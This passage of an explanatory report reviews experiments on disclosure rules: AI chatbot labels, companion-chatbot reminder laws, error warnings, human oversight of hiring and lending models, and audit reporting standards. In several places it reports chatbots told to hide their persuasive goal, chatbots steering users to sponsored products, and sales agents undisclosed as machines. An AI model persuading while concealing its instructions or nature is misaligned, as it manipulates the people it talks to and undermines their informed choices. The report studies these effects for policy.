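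The AI label had no measurable effect. The researchers had decided in advance that a difference of less than 3.7 points would count as practically none, and their test ruled out anything larger. This is stronger evidence than failing to find an effect, which could mean that the sample was too small. People did not overlook the label, since 97.8% of those shown it remembered it.

The likely explanation is that the label told them nothing new. In every group, including the one without a label, 98% to 99% said they had talked to an AI chatbot. If u is the share of people who would otherwise take the chatbot for a human, and e is how much finding out would change their response, the average effect of a notice is roughly

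u × e.

In this experiment u, the share of people who did not already know they were talking to a machine, was at most 2%. Even if finding out had wiped out the entire 12.6-point shift among them, the average would have moved by only about a quarter of a point, too little for an experiment of this size to detect. In the loan calls u must have been large, because four fifths of sales could not have disappeared if most customers had already known.

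So this result alone does not show whether knowing a persuader is a machine protects anyone. Work that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite suggests such knowledge does not. Boissin and colleagues (2025) found that conversations with a language model were about as persuasive whether people believed they were talking to an AI or a human, and Gallegos and colleagues (2026) found that labelling written messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. For persuasion, e seems close to zero, so a notice would do little even where people mistook the machine for a human.

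Quoting the chatbot's instructions halved the persuasive effect. People in that group also rated the chat more manipulative and the chatbot about 5 points colder on a 100-point scale, and they supported stronger penalties for the campaign behind it. The experiment cannot show which part of the card caused these effects. The order to conceal the goal may have alarmed people more than the goal itself, and many real campaigns would have no such order to reveal. A rule requiring this disclosure would also depend on companies reporting their instructions honestly.

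A vaguer warning may not be enough. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports two experiments in which 2,012 frequent readers of e-books chose a real title to keep, some of them with a chatbot that steered them towards sponsored books. One version warned people that the chatbot would promote some products and marked those products "Sponsored", but this did not appear to offset the steering. These shoppers still had to guess how the chatbot would steer them, whereas the British participants could read their chatbot's instructions. The subject also differed, and people may be harder to sway on politics than on which book to choose.

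### Trust, comfort and confiding

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that the AI label barely changed people's warmth towards the chatbot or their sense of manipulation. The Portuguese brief reports that telling customers they are dealing with an AI sales agent can lower trust even if the agent works perfectly, and attributes this to people generally preferring humans to machines. The two findings are compatible if the customers in the Portuguese research were less sure at the start what they were talking to.

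A notice that a companion chatbot is a machine could reduce the comfort people get from it. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) cites work by Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), who reported that AI can help people feel heard but that an AI label diminishes the effect.

Researchers disagree about whether telling people that a chatbot is a machine makes them confide more or less. PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* describes an experiment in which 22 adults talked to two chatbots with the same script, one introduced as "Chatbot D12" and the other as a human research assistant called Sam. They revealed more to Sam. Celeste Campos-Castillo, a media researcher at Michigan State University, argues that people often confide in a chatbot because they know it is not human and so will not judge them or gossip. The experiment is too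 small to settle the question, and the answer may depend on what people are confiding, since someone who is ashamed may prefer a machine and someone who wants sympathy may prefer a person.

### Reminders for users of companion chatbots

New York and California both require reminders every three hours, but New York's law covers all users. According to the New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025), operators must give notice at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours while it continues. The notice must state that the user is not communicating with a human.

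An early version of California's companion chatbot bill would have required a notice that the chatbot is a machine, shown to all users at the start of a conversation and every three hours, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2025), an analysis for an April 2025 hearing. The enacted law, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), limits the three-hour reminder to known minors and adds a suggestion to take a break.

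Nobody seems to have tested either reminder before adoption. The Senate committee's analysis describes the suicide of a 14-year-old who had grown close to a chatbot and quotes letters from both sides, but it cites no test of the reminder or its three-hour interval. No randomised trial of periodic reminders appears to have been published since. That interval may be too long for the reminder to affect most people. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2025) puts average use of Character.AI, a popular companion app, at around two hours a day, so the average user would not reach the first reminder even if all of that use came in one sitting.

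Campos-Castillo and Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, argued in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in February 2026 that reminding users they are talking to a machine may fail or do harm. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarizes their argument that people who are attached to a chatbot already know what it is. Reminding them may even deepen the attachment, because people confide more readily in something that cannot judge them, and confiding builds closeness. Reminders may also hurt users who draw support from a chatbot and are sad that it is not a person, and may make lonely users feel lonelier. In the worst case, Campos-Castillo fears, a user might think of suicide as a way of joining the chatbot, a wish that appeared in the final message of one young person who died.

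*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) found that knowing the AI was artificial did not prevent guilt, grief or distress among teenagers who relied too heavily on companion chatbots. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) likewise found that people attached emotional significance to conversations they knew were artificial.

Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who supports the laws, accepted in Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots* (2025) that users know they are talking to an AI. He argued that they come to treat it as human anyway, and that the reminder interrupts this process. On this view, the reminder works by bringing a known fact back to mind, an effect the formula u × e leaves out. University of British Columbia researchers said in UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) that reminders in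 the chat could help, partly because some users may not know they are talking to an AI.

Neither side has the evidence it needs. The studies of attached users included people who had become attached despite knowing they were talking to a machine, but could not count people who had stayed unattached because they knew. Similarly, interviews with smokers would show that they know the risks, but not whether warnings had deterred other people. The persistent banner in the British experiment changed nothing, which is only weak evidence against Bores because the chats were with a stranger's political campaign and lasted at most six turns. The fear that reminders cause harm rests on users' accounts of sadness and a few tragic cases, which cannot show whether, or how often, a reminder would make things worse.

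Laestadius and Campos-Castillo ask for research on the wording and timing of reminders, including when to pause them because the user is in distress, but they do not want to abolish them.

A trial of this kind is feasible. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, ran a four-week randomised experiment in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. They assigned people to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation, and these assignments had no significant effect on outcomes such as loneliness. People who chose to use the chatbot more fared worse, but they may have been lonelier to begin with. Although the experiment did not include a notice that the chatbot was a machine, the same design could be used to test one.

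Such a trial would have to separate the effect of telling people they are talking to a machine from the effect of interrupting them after three hours, since the laws combine the two. One group could see "You have been chatting for three hours", another "You are talking to an AI", another both, and a control group nothing. Without this comparison, researchers could not tell whether a drop in use came entirely from the interruption. If it did, a gentler message that never mentions the machine might reduce use as much without the distress.

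A month-long trial with a thousand people could show changes in time spent, mood and loneliness, but not in the gravest harms, such as suicidal crises. Suppose that one user in 1,000 has a suicidal crisis in a given month and that reminders raise this rate by half. The researchers would need about 78,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Only the companies have that many users, and any such trial would need a way to stop early. An editorial on the Californian law, *When Compliance Is Not Safety*, argues that a distressed teenager's safety late at night depends on how the chatbot responds, which no reminder changes.

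### What the notice is for

The same experiment can count as a success or a failure, depending on what the notice was supposed to do.

| Goal | What to measure | Loan calls (Luo and colleagues) | AI label (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less deception | Share of people who know they are talking to an AI | Many customers had evidently assumed a human | Nearly everyone knew without the label |
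| Informed choice | Whether decisions change once people know | Most buyers decided differently | Nothing changed, because people already knew |
| Less influence | Change in purchases or opinions | Purchases fell by four fifths | No reduction |
| Less dependence | Time spent, attachment, contact with other people | Not measured | Not measured |

The study of loan calls appeared in a marketing journal, where a fall in sales is a problem to solve. A regulator who wants people to make informed choices would not see the same fall as a failure of the notice, because it shows that customers cared whether they were talking to a machine and that the company had been making some sales only because it didn't tell them.

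The experiment also does not show that the notice made customers better off. Luo and colleagues attribute the fall in purchases to prejudice against machines, since the chatbot was objectively competent. If they are right, some customers turned down a loan that would have suited them, though others may have avoided one they did not need. To find out, researchers would have had to compare the customers' finances a year or two later. A regulator needs that comparison if the aim is to improve people's finances, but not if the aim is to let people refuse a machine for any reason.

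The British result is ambiguous in the same way. The Commission aims to prevent deception and manipulation, but in that setting there was no deception left for the label to prevent, and the label did not reduce manipulation. The experiment supports countering manipulation with a notice about the chatbot's instructions, which Article 50 does not require.

New York's reminder has at least two official purposes. Bores wants it to interrupt emotional attachment. The governor's announcement, reproduced in Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State*, lists it under the heading "Interrupt extended use". Suppose a trial found that reminders cut use by ten minutes a day, left attachment unchanged and made the loneliest tenth of users slightly sadder. The governor could call the result a success, Bores could call it a disappointment, and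 Laestadius and Campos-Castillo could say the loneliest users confirmed their fears. The state would have to name the main outcome before the trial began, and decide how much added distress it would accept for an improvement in that outcome, so that each of them couldn't pick the most convenient number afterwards.

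## Do error warnings and human review help people catch AI mistakes?

A user who knows that a chatbot is a machine still does not know which of its answers are wrong. Some rules and company policies call for a warning that the system makes errors. Others require a person to review the system's output before it affects someone, such as a job or loan applicant. Both aim to get people to reject wrong output and keep right output. Researchers can test either one by planting errors and counting how many of them people catch.

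### Following right advice and rejecting wrong advice

Researchers call this goal appropriate reliance. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, measure it by asking people a question, showing them an AI's advice and letting them answer again. Where the advice differs from the first answer, they calculate two rates:

- how often people switch to the advice when it is better than their own answer
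- how often people keep their own answer when the advice is no better

People under-rely on AI when they reject its correct answers and over-rely on it when they accept its wrong ones. A warning can reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance. For example, if a shop's refund chatbot gives 900 of 1,000 customers the right answer, a warning can help some of the other 100 notice the mistake but also lead some of the 900 to reject a correct answer.

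| | Right answer (900 customers) | Wrong answer (100 customers) | Good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 855 follow it | 5 reject it | 860 |
| Warning that lowers all trust | 720 follow it | 20 reject it | 740 |
| Warning that helps people spot errors | 846 follow it | 40 reject it | 886 |

With the warning that lowers trust in all answers, customers catch four times as many errors, but 120 more of them end up with a bad decision. The table assumes that everyone who rejects a right answer ends up with a wrong one. Customers who open the written policy instead lose only a minute, so doubting a right answer does much less harm when it leads them to check.

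Let a be the share of answers that are right, x the number of percentage points by which a warning reduces the following of right answers, and y the number by which it increases the rejection of wrong ones. The warning improves decisions only if

(1 − a) × y > a × x.

Suppose a warning lowers people's accuracy by x points when the chatbot is right and raises it by y points when the chatbot is wrong. If the chatbot is right 90% of the time, the warning improves overall accuracy only if y is more than nine times x. If the chatbot is right half the time, y only has to be larger than x. Researchers often make half of the advice wrong so that they have enough errors to study, which makes any warning that lowers trust look better than it would in use.

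### A standing line that the system can make mistakes

*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested the line "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info" on 186 fourth-year medical students. The students diagnosed three written cases, then read advice, presented as ChatGPT's, that argued for the other of two possible diagnoses. A random half also saw the warning, prominently displayed. Students changed 15.3% of their diagnoses without the warning and 15.9% with it.

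The study's title overstates its result. The 95% range is compatible with a rate of about 8% to 32% under the warning. The students also relied so little on the advice that a warning could not reduce their reliance much. Because the researchers made every case ambiguous, the trial measures how much students defer to ChatGPT but not whether they defer when they should.

Bo and colleagues found that a general warning helped in one of two tasks. They asked 400 American online workers to answer two hard logic questions from the law school admission test and to estimate by eye how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two photographed jars. Correct answers earned a small bonus. The workers received advice from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and the researchers made the advice good and bad about equally often. One group saw the advice unchanged. A second also saw a reminder to verify it, since the chatbot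 might not have complete information. A third saw the words the model was least sure of highlighted in red, and a fourth saw the reasoning without the final answer.

The first two columns of figures below show what people did on the logic questions when the advice contradicted them. The last two are calculated from those rates.

| Version of the advice | Followed when right | Rejected when wrong | Correct decisions if advice is right half the time | Correct decisions if advice is right nine times in ten |
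|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% | 55% | 64% |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 56% | 64% | 70% |
| Doubtful words highlighted | 52% | 62% | 57% | 53% |
| Final answer left out | 58% | 63% | 61% | 59% |

All three interventions beat plain advice at the experiment's error rate. But when the advice is right nine times in ten, highlighting and leaving out the answer do worse than plain advice. In a sample this small, the drops in people's use of correct advice could be due to chance, so the reversal does not prove that these two designs do harm. It does show that the ranking of warnings can depend on how often the AI errs, and models have improved a great deal since 2024.

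The reminder was the only version that improved both rates. People who saw it were 1.62 times as likely to follow right advice as wrong advice, compared with 1.17 times for people who saw plain advice (p = 0.04). This is modest evidence from a study with many comparisons. No version made people better at telling good advice from bad in the jar task, and Bo and colleagues expect users to learn to ignore a fixed reminder.

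*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed research on how people handle wrong answers from AI and found the weakest and most mixed effects for general warnings. More specific information seems to help more. The review cites work by Cabrera and colleagues in which descriptions of where an AI system tends to fail helped people spot its errors in three kinds of task. A customer knows what to check after reading "This chatbot often gets refund deadlines wrong", but not after reading "This chatbot can make mistakes".

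Most of these studies cannot show why a warning failed. All 18 that Blanchard and colleagues tabulate examine whether people relied on the advice, but only six examine whether people checked it, and only two examine whether they doubted it. The reason matters because a warning that nobody reads needs a different fix from one that makes people doubt an answer they cannot check.

Companies may also want a general warning for legal protection, but that protection appears limited. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

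### Doubt about a particular answer

A warning shown only beside doubtful answers should work better than a notice shown with every answer because it leaves the rest unmarked. The red highlighting in the Toronto experiment was this type of warning, but it marked individual words, and a model can have low confidence in the wording of a true sentence. The highlighting also lowered people's ratings of how accurate and helpful the advice was.

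There is better evidence for stating the doubt in words. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports a September 2023 experiment in which 404 Americans answered eight yes-or-no medical questions using any source they liked. One group had no AI. The others saw answers that the researchers had collected from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing that July, four right and four wrong. In two of these groups, half of the answers opened with a hedge, either first-person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems...").

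| Group | Gave the same answer as the AI | Gave the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

Only the first-person hedge produced a statistically significant gain in accuracy. Either wording would satisfy a law requiring "a statement of uncertainty." Even the first-person hedge only returned people's accuracy to about what it would have been without the assistant, which was wrong half the time.

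Because the researchers placed hedges at random on both right and wrong answers, their results can be used to estimate when a hedge helps. In the first-person group, a hedge lowered participants' accuracy from 92.2% to 89.2% when the AI was right and raised it from 43.6% to 52.0% when the AI was wrong. By the formula above, a first-person hedge helps only when the AI's answer has less than about a 74% chance of being right. For the impersonal hedge, the threshold is about 57%. A developer whose model could identify its own weak answers would therefore do better to hedge only those. But Kim and colleagues cite research showing that the doubt models expressed at the time matched their real error rates poorly, so a rule on hedging would require testing the model as well as its users.

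Labels on some AI images can make people trust unlabelled images more, and hedges on some AI answers might likewise make people trust unhedged answers more. The first-person hedges seem to have had the opposite effect. People who saw them avoided the AI's unhedged errors 43.6% of the time, compared with 33.0% for people who never saw a hedge, although these are rough estimates from separate statistical models. The impersonal hedges made no such difference.

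The same study shows why a regulator should not rely on people's own reports of how often they check an AI's answers. People with access to the AI said they had used its linked sources for 64% to 72% of the questions, but the software recorded a click on a link for only 31% to 35%. Some people may have counted reading the titles as using the sources.

### Screens and delays

Some designs interrupt people who would otherwise ignore a warning. Web browsers, for example, warn about unsafe sites with a screen that users must dismiss. The clearest evidence on AI advice comes from interfaces that require thought as well as a click. *Who Thinks First?* (2026) summarises a 2021 study in which Buçinca and colleagues tested designs that required people to reason about a problem before they saw the AI's recommendation. Such designs can reduce reliance on wrong advice, but often make the system less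 pleasant to use.

They can also drive people away from good advice. Bo and colleagues left out the final answer, so people had to work it out from the reasoning. In the jar task, this raised the rate at which people resisted bad advice from 15% to 43%, counting any movement towards the advice as reliance. It also lowered the use of good advice from 91% to 67%. By the same formula, the gain outweighs the loss only if about 46% or more of the advice is bad. People also spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to the time they took on their first answer.

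An enforced delay is simpler to write into a rule than a requirement to think, but people can wait without thinking. *Who Thinks First?* compares a version in which the AI unlocks once the user has engaged with the task and one in which it unlocks after a similar wait, whatever the user has done. A regulator considering a mandatory ten-second pause would need the same comparison, because the pause may bring no benefit if people spend it looking at another window. The length of the delay matters too. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) describes earlier work with pauses and clarifying questions in conversations, where too little friction left people skimming and too much became a burden. That work supports testing several lengths of delay, but it does not estimate how many errors a given delay would catch.

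### The duty of human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including those used in recruitment and lending, to prevent or minimise risks such as violations of fundamental rights. An amending regulation, published on 24 July 2026 according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026), postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says the delay was partly because companies needed technical standards and guidelines first. Experiments could therefore still influence how those standards define adequate oversight.

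The duty to review AI output relies on reviewers rejecting the output they should reject. Ben Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argued that they generally don't, and that oversight rules therefore do damage by giving agencies a reason to adopt flawed algorithms and a way to avoid blame for the harm. Part of the concern is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny.

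The Commission's Joint Research Centre tested human oversight directly in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024). The researchers first had 528 members of the public play the part of applicants, who added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a loan to repay. They used the results to train models that predicted which applicants would do well. The models were random forests, an older technique that combines many decision trees, rather than language models.

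In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Their pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had performed. One group decided alone, a second had a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans.

The professionals followed the two models equally but not closely, choosing the recommended applicant only about 55% of the time even when the model graded the two applicants quite differently. This modest influence still changed who got the job or loan. Professionals who decided alone favoured women, while those with the generic model discriminated against women and against Italians. The fair model removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias.

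The researchers had also warned the professionals with the generic model that it took gender and nationality into account and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. They had told them how much weight it gave each characteristic, too. These professionals still followed it as much as the other group followed the fair model.

The EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's own account of the study, concludes that oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The first claim is well supported. The second depends on what oversight is compared with, and the experiment had no group in which the model decided by itself. Without reviewers, the generic model's top choice would have been selected every time, so the reviewers probably reduced the effect of its bias. They also reduced the effect of the fair model's advice. Human review may therefore lead to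 fairer decisions than full automation when the model is biased, but less fair decisions when the model is fair.

The professionals also had only a few euros at stake and saw little more than a table of six characteristics. A real employer might review decisions more carefully, but later interviews and workshops with 13 participants gave little reason to expect that. These participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness if the two conflicted. They also wanted guidance on when to override a recommendation and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well.

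University of Washington researchers found something similar for race. According to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, participants chose three of five candidates to interview, first alone and then with simulated AI suggestions that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. Their choices mirrored the bias in the suggestions.

AI errors can mislead experts too. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which 44 physicians, who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, worked through six fictitious cases and could consult GPT-4o. About 70% did so. Physicians whose version contained deliberate, clinically significant errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those with an error-free version. Since every physician had taken the course, the trial does not show how much the course helped.

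### Deciding what counts as a mistake

Researchers know which suggestions are wrong in a medical case, but people disagree about which are wrong in hiring. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the generic model predicted performance more accurately than the fair one (about 91% to 92%, against 85%), and most professionals would have earned more by following either model every time. A professional who overrode the generic model to avoid discriminating might be wrong about who would do the job better but right about the law.

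*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains that it is hard to show in court that an AI system unduly influenced a reviewer unless there is an agreed correct outcome. For now, expert testimony is the only workable way to prove such influence.

Walter (2023), writing for the German economic research institute ZEW while the Act was still a proposal, argued that human review should have to be tested, and that the law should not rely on it if tests find that it fails to prevent harm or makes it worse. An employer could run such a test by mixing recommendations it knows to be discriminatory into the ordinary ones, then counting how many discriminatory and how many sound recommendations its reviewers reject. The regulator would have to say in advance what counts as discriminatory, and how many wrongly rejected applicants it would accept for each bad recommendation caught.

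## Did experiments predict the effects of financial reporting rules?

Most AI disclosure rules are too new for anyone to compare their predicted effects with their actual ones. In accounting, researchers have long shown mock company reports to investors, executives and people eligible for jury service to predict what a proposed rule would do, and others have studied what happened once the rule took effect.

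Reporting standards specify what companies, or the auditors who check their accounts, must publish and in what form. In the United States, the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) writes the standards for companies and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) writes those for auditors. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, oversees both. The Financial Reporting Council writes Britain's auditing standards, and dozens of other countries use standards from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board.

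Before a standard takes effect, almost no company publishes reports in the new form, so researchers have few real examples to study. Experimenters instead write such reports themselves. According to *The art of conversation*, a review of research on audit reports (Minutti-Meza, 2021), this let researchers test regulators' draft wording while the rules were still under discussion.

### A paragraph about the hardest parts of the audit

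For decades an audit report was in effect a pass or a fail. More than 98% of listed American companies passed, and their reports used nearly identical wording, according to Klevak, Livnat and colleagues in *Are Critical Audit Matters Informative?*. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators in several countries decided that investors should learn more from auditors.

Under the new rules, auditors must describe the hardest parts of the audit, called critical audit matters in the American standard and key audit matters elsewhere. The American standard requires them to concern accounts or disclosures that are material, meaning large or important enough to affect an investor's decision, and to have involved "especially challenging, subjective, or complex auditor judgment". Suppose a retailer has bought a rival and lists £300 million of goodwill, the part of the price that exceeded the value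 of the rival's identifiable assets. Whether the goodwill is still worth that much depends on the retailer's forecasts of its own sales. The auditor would name goodwill as a key audit matter, explain why the forecasts were hard to judge, and describe how it tested them.

Britain introduced the duty for its main listed companies in September 2013, and 67 jurisdictions had adopted the international version by January 2020. The PCAOB's rule, adopted in 2017, has applied to the largest American companies since June 2019.

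### What investors did in experiments

*Do critical audit matter paragraphs in the audit report change nonprofessional investors' decision ...?* (Christensen, Glover and Wolfe, 2014) tested the American proposal three years before its adoption. The participants were business school graduates who invest in individual shares. One group read a standard audit report. Another read a report with a paragraph about the audit of fair value estimates, which predict what an asset would sell for. A third group got the same information in the footnotes that management writes. People who read the paragraph in the audit report were more likely to change their investment decision than either of the other groups.

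The footnote group makes the design strong because its members had the same facts, so part of the effect came from hearing them from the auditor. The effect shrank when another paragraph offered a resolution of the problem. The final American rule requires auditors to describe how they dealt with each matter, so it differs somewhat from the version that had the strongest effect in the experiment.

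Other experiments had mixed results. Minutti-Meza describes an eye-tracking experiment by Sirois and colleagues in which people looked at the related parts of the accounts sooner, and gave them more attention, when the auditor had flagged a subject. Carver and Trinkle found that the paragraphs flagging such subjects made the audit report harder to read and did not change amateur investors' estimates of the company's value.

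The PCAOB considered this research before it adopted the rule. In its Federal Register release (2017), the board called the early findings inconclusive and noted that some researchers had tested an earlier draft of the rule. It also warned that experiments could overstate the effect if new information stood out more to participants than to people in a real market. The board went ahead largely because investors had asked for more informative reports throughout the consultation.

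### What share prices did in Britain

Britain offers the best test of the rule because it at first applied only to companies with a premium listing on the London Stock Exchange, and not to the smaller companies on the exchange's Alternative Investment Market. Gutierrez, Minutti-Meza and colleagues (2018) compared the two groups for two years before the change and two years after. They measured how far share prices moved, up or down, around the publication of the annual report, and how many shares changed hands. Neither measure rose for the companies under the new rule relative to the others.

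Lennox, Schmidt and Thompson (2022), in *Why are expanded audit reports not informative to investors?*, confirmed that share prices barely responded to the reports and tested three possible reasons. Prices did not respond over longer periods either, which counted against the idea that investors needed time to digest the reports. Statistical tests relating share prices to the accounts suggested that the reported risks did matter to a company's value, which counted against the idea that they were irrelevant. The third possible reason was that investors already knew about the risks. The researchers searched earlier annual reports, earnings announcements and transcripts of calls with analysts, and found that companies had already disclosed the vast majority of them.

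To check that their sample was large enough, Lennox and colleagues calculated the smallest price movement they had an 80% chance of detecting. It was 0.187% for each additional risk in the report, or about a penny on a £5 share, and about 0.3% for risks the company had not mentioned before. Any average effect on prices was therefore probably tiny.

The rules partly explain this. The international standard tells auditors to avoid inappropriately giving original information about a company, because disclosure is management's job. In the experiments, by contrast, the paragraph was often the most striking thing on the page. Minutti-Meza gives the example of Carillion, a British construction contractor that collapsed in 2018. Its auditor's report for 2016 named contract revenue and goodwill as key matters, and alleged irregularities later surfaced in those areas, but the wording gave investors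 little reason to question the company's figures.

The PCAOB had reasoned that auditors' disclosures might be more useful for companies that few analysts follow, since investors have fewer other sources. Britain extended the rule to the Alternative Investment Market in 2017, which allowed a test of this idea. Gutierrez and colleagues found only a marginal rise in trading around the annual reports of these small companies, and it depended heavily on how they measured it.

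### The American reviews, and a study that disagrees

The American evidence is mostly similar. In their first review, PCAOB staff examined 2,220 of the new audit reports and found little sign that most investors responded, according to *Critical Audit Matters*, an account on the trade blog Radical Compliance. Two years later, the staff's *Further Evidence on the Initial Impact of Critical Audit Matter Requirements* (2022) again found no average response in the market data. But 80% of investors who read the critical audit matters said they used them to identify key financial reporting risks.

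That figure leaves out everyone who didn't read the critical audit matters, and in the first review most investors who responded had heard of them but had not examined many closely. It is also self-reported, and people can overstate what they do, as Kim and colleagues found for people's use of an AI's sources. In June 2023, the PCAOB Investor Advisory Group's *Improving Critical Audit Matter Disclosures* reviewed the disclosures and recommended changes.

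Klevak and colleagues do find a market reaction in their analysis of 2,029 audit reports that companies filed between July 2019 and May 2020. Where auditors reported more matters or wrote about them at greater length, share prices did worse around the filing and became more volatile, and analysts cut their earnings forecasts further. Analysts and executives also discussed many of the same subjects in the next quarter's earnings calls.

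This study is weaker evidence about the rule than the British ones, because it compares companies with many matters to companies with few. Companies with many matters tend to be more complicated, and investors may have had other reasons to worry about them. The timing adds to the problem, because about 71% of the reports came out in February 2020, when the pandemic began to affect the stock markets, and investors may have first sold shares in companies whose accounts rested on uncertain estimates. Klevak and colleagues controlled for earnings surprises and for what executives had said on earlier calls, but no control could fully remove these problems.

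The disagreement is smaller than it looks, though, because an average price reaction near zero can hide reactions at some companies. Huang (2021), in *Do Critical Audit Matter Disclosures Impact Investor Behavior?*, compared companies under the rule with others and found no average price reaction, but prices fell at companies whose shares many traders had already bet against. Huang thinks investors use the matters to confirm opinions they already hold. The American Accounting Association's *Unveiling the Impact of the U.S. Critical Audit Matter Disclosure Requirement*, a summary of work by Burke and colleagues (2023), likewise reports that the disclosures gave the market no new information overall, with limited early evidence that prices fell when a matter was unexpected.

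### What executives and directors did

Experimenters had their clearest success with the people who prepare the accounts. Before the American rule existed, Stephen Fuller asked working financial executives to decide how much to disclose about an accounting estimate. According to the Federal Register, they disclosed most when they knew that the auditor's report would describe the estimate in detail and that the audit committee (the directors who oversee the audit) was strict. Executives have an obvious motive to do this, since it looks bad if the auditor tells investors more about a problem than the company does.

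Burke and colleagues later found that companies under the rule had changed the footnotes that the critical audit matters referred to. An early version of their work, which Klevak and colleagues cite, describes these footnotes as longer and more uncertain in tone. This change is in the same direction as Fuller's result. It is doubtful that investors gained, because a longer footnote full of cautious words may tell them nothing they can use, and there was no sign in share prices that they had learned anything useful.

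Another experiment's prediction seems to have been wrong. Yoon Ju Kang found that experienced audit committee members asked fewer probing questions when they knew the auditor would discuss an estimate publicly. The PCAOB doubted that an experiment could recreate the legal responsibility that audit committee members bear. When its staff later interviewed audit committee chairs, most said that their conversations with auditors had not changed. But few directors would tell their regulator that they had stopped asking hard questions, so the interviews are not conclusive.

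The board had also hoped that auditors would work harder on matters they had to describe in public. Radical Compliance reports that only 3% of audit partners had made significant changes to their procedures. The board's staff found no significant effect on audit fees, and the PCAOB's *Evidence on the Initial Impact of Critical Audit Matter Requirements* (2020) reports no evidence of significant unintended consequences.

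### Mock jurors and the auditor's liability

Audit firms worried that the new paragraphs would be used against them in court. If an investor lost money when accounts turned out to be wrong and sued the auditor, a jury would see that the auditor had known the figure was risky. But jurors might decide that the investor had been warned.

Gimbar, Hansen and Ozlanski (2016) concluded in *The Effects of Critical Audit Matter Paragraphs and Accounting Standard Precision on Auditor Liability* that critical audit matter paragraphs can increase an auditor's liability. Jurors tend to excuse an auditor who approved accounts that complied with a precise standard, since the standard left little choice. A critical audit matter weakens that excuse because it shows that the auditor had room for judgement. *Effects of the concept release on the auditor's reporting model*, a thesis on the PCAOB's first consultation,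 found that mock jurors were more likely to find against the auditor if the report contained a paragraph emphasising some part of the accounts. It made no difference whether the paragraph concerned the account that later proved wrong.

Steven Kachelmeier, Jaime Schmidt and Kristen Valentine found the opposite when they showed mock reports to practising attorneys, financial analysts and investors. *New ‘Critical Audit Matters’ Serve as Warning for Investors* (UT News, 2016) reports that the paragraphs worked as an implied disclaimer and could lower the risk of litigation. Brasel and colleagues also found lower liability. In later work, Kachelmeier's team traced the difference to how uncertain the disputed figure was, since a warning is more persuasive when the number was clearly hard to measure.

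The experiments gave the PCAOB no usable forecast. The board called the results sometimes contradictory and added that jurors' opinions of an auditor's responsibility may be a poor proxy for actual liability. Lawyers usually settle suits against auditors, so there are few verdicts to check the predictions against. The number of matters that audit firms reported provides an indirect check. If firms had believed that each matter protected them, they would have had a reason to report many, as some researchers and commenters expected. In the first year, the average was 1.7 matters per report, and half of the companies had only one.

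### Where to print comprehensive income

The requirement for auditors added text to a report. A dispute over comprehensive income was only about where companies should print figures they would publish anyway.

Net income, a company's bottom line, leaves out some gains and losses, such as changes in the market value of certain investments that the company has not yet sold. Comprehensive income includes them. When the FASB required companies to report comprehensive income in 1997, it let them put it either in a statement of performance, like the one that shows net income, or in the statement of changes in shareholders' equity, which fewer readers study.

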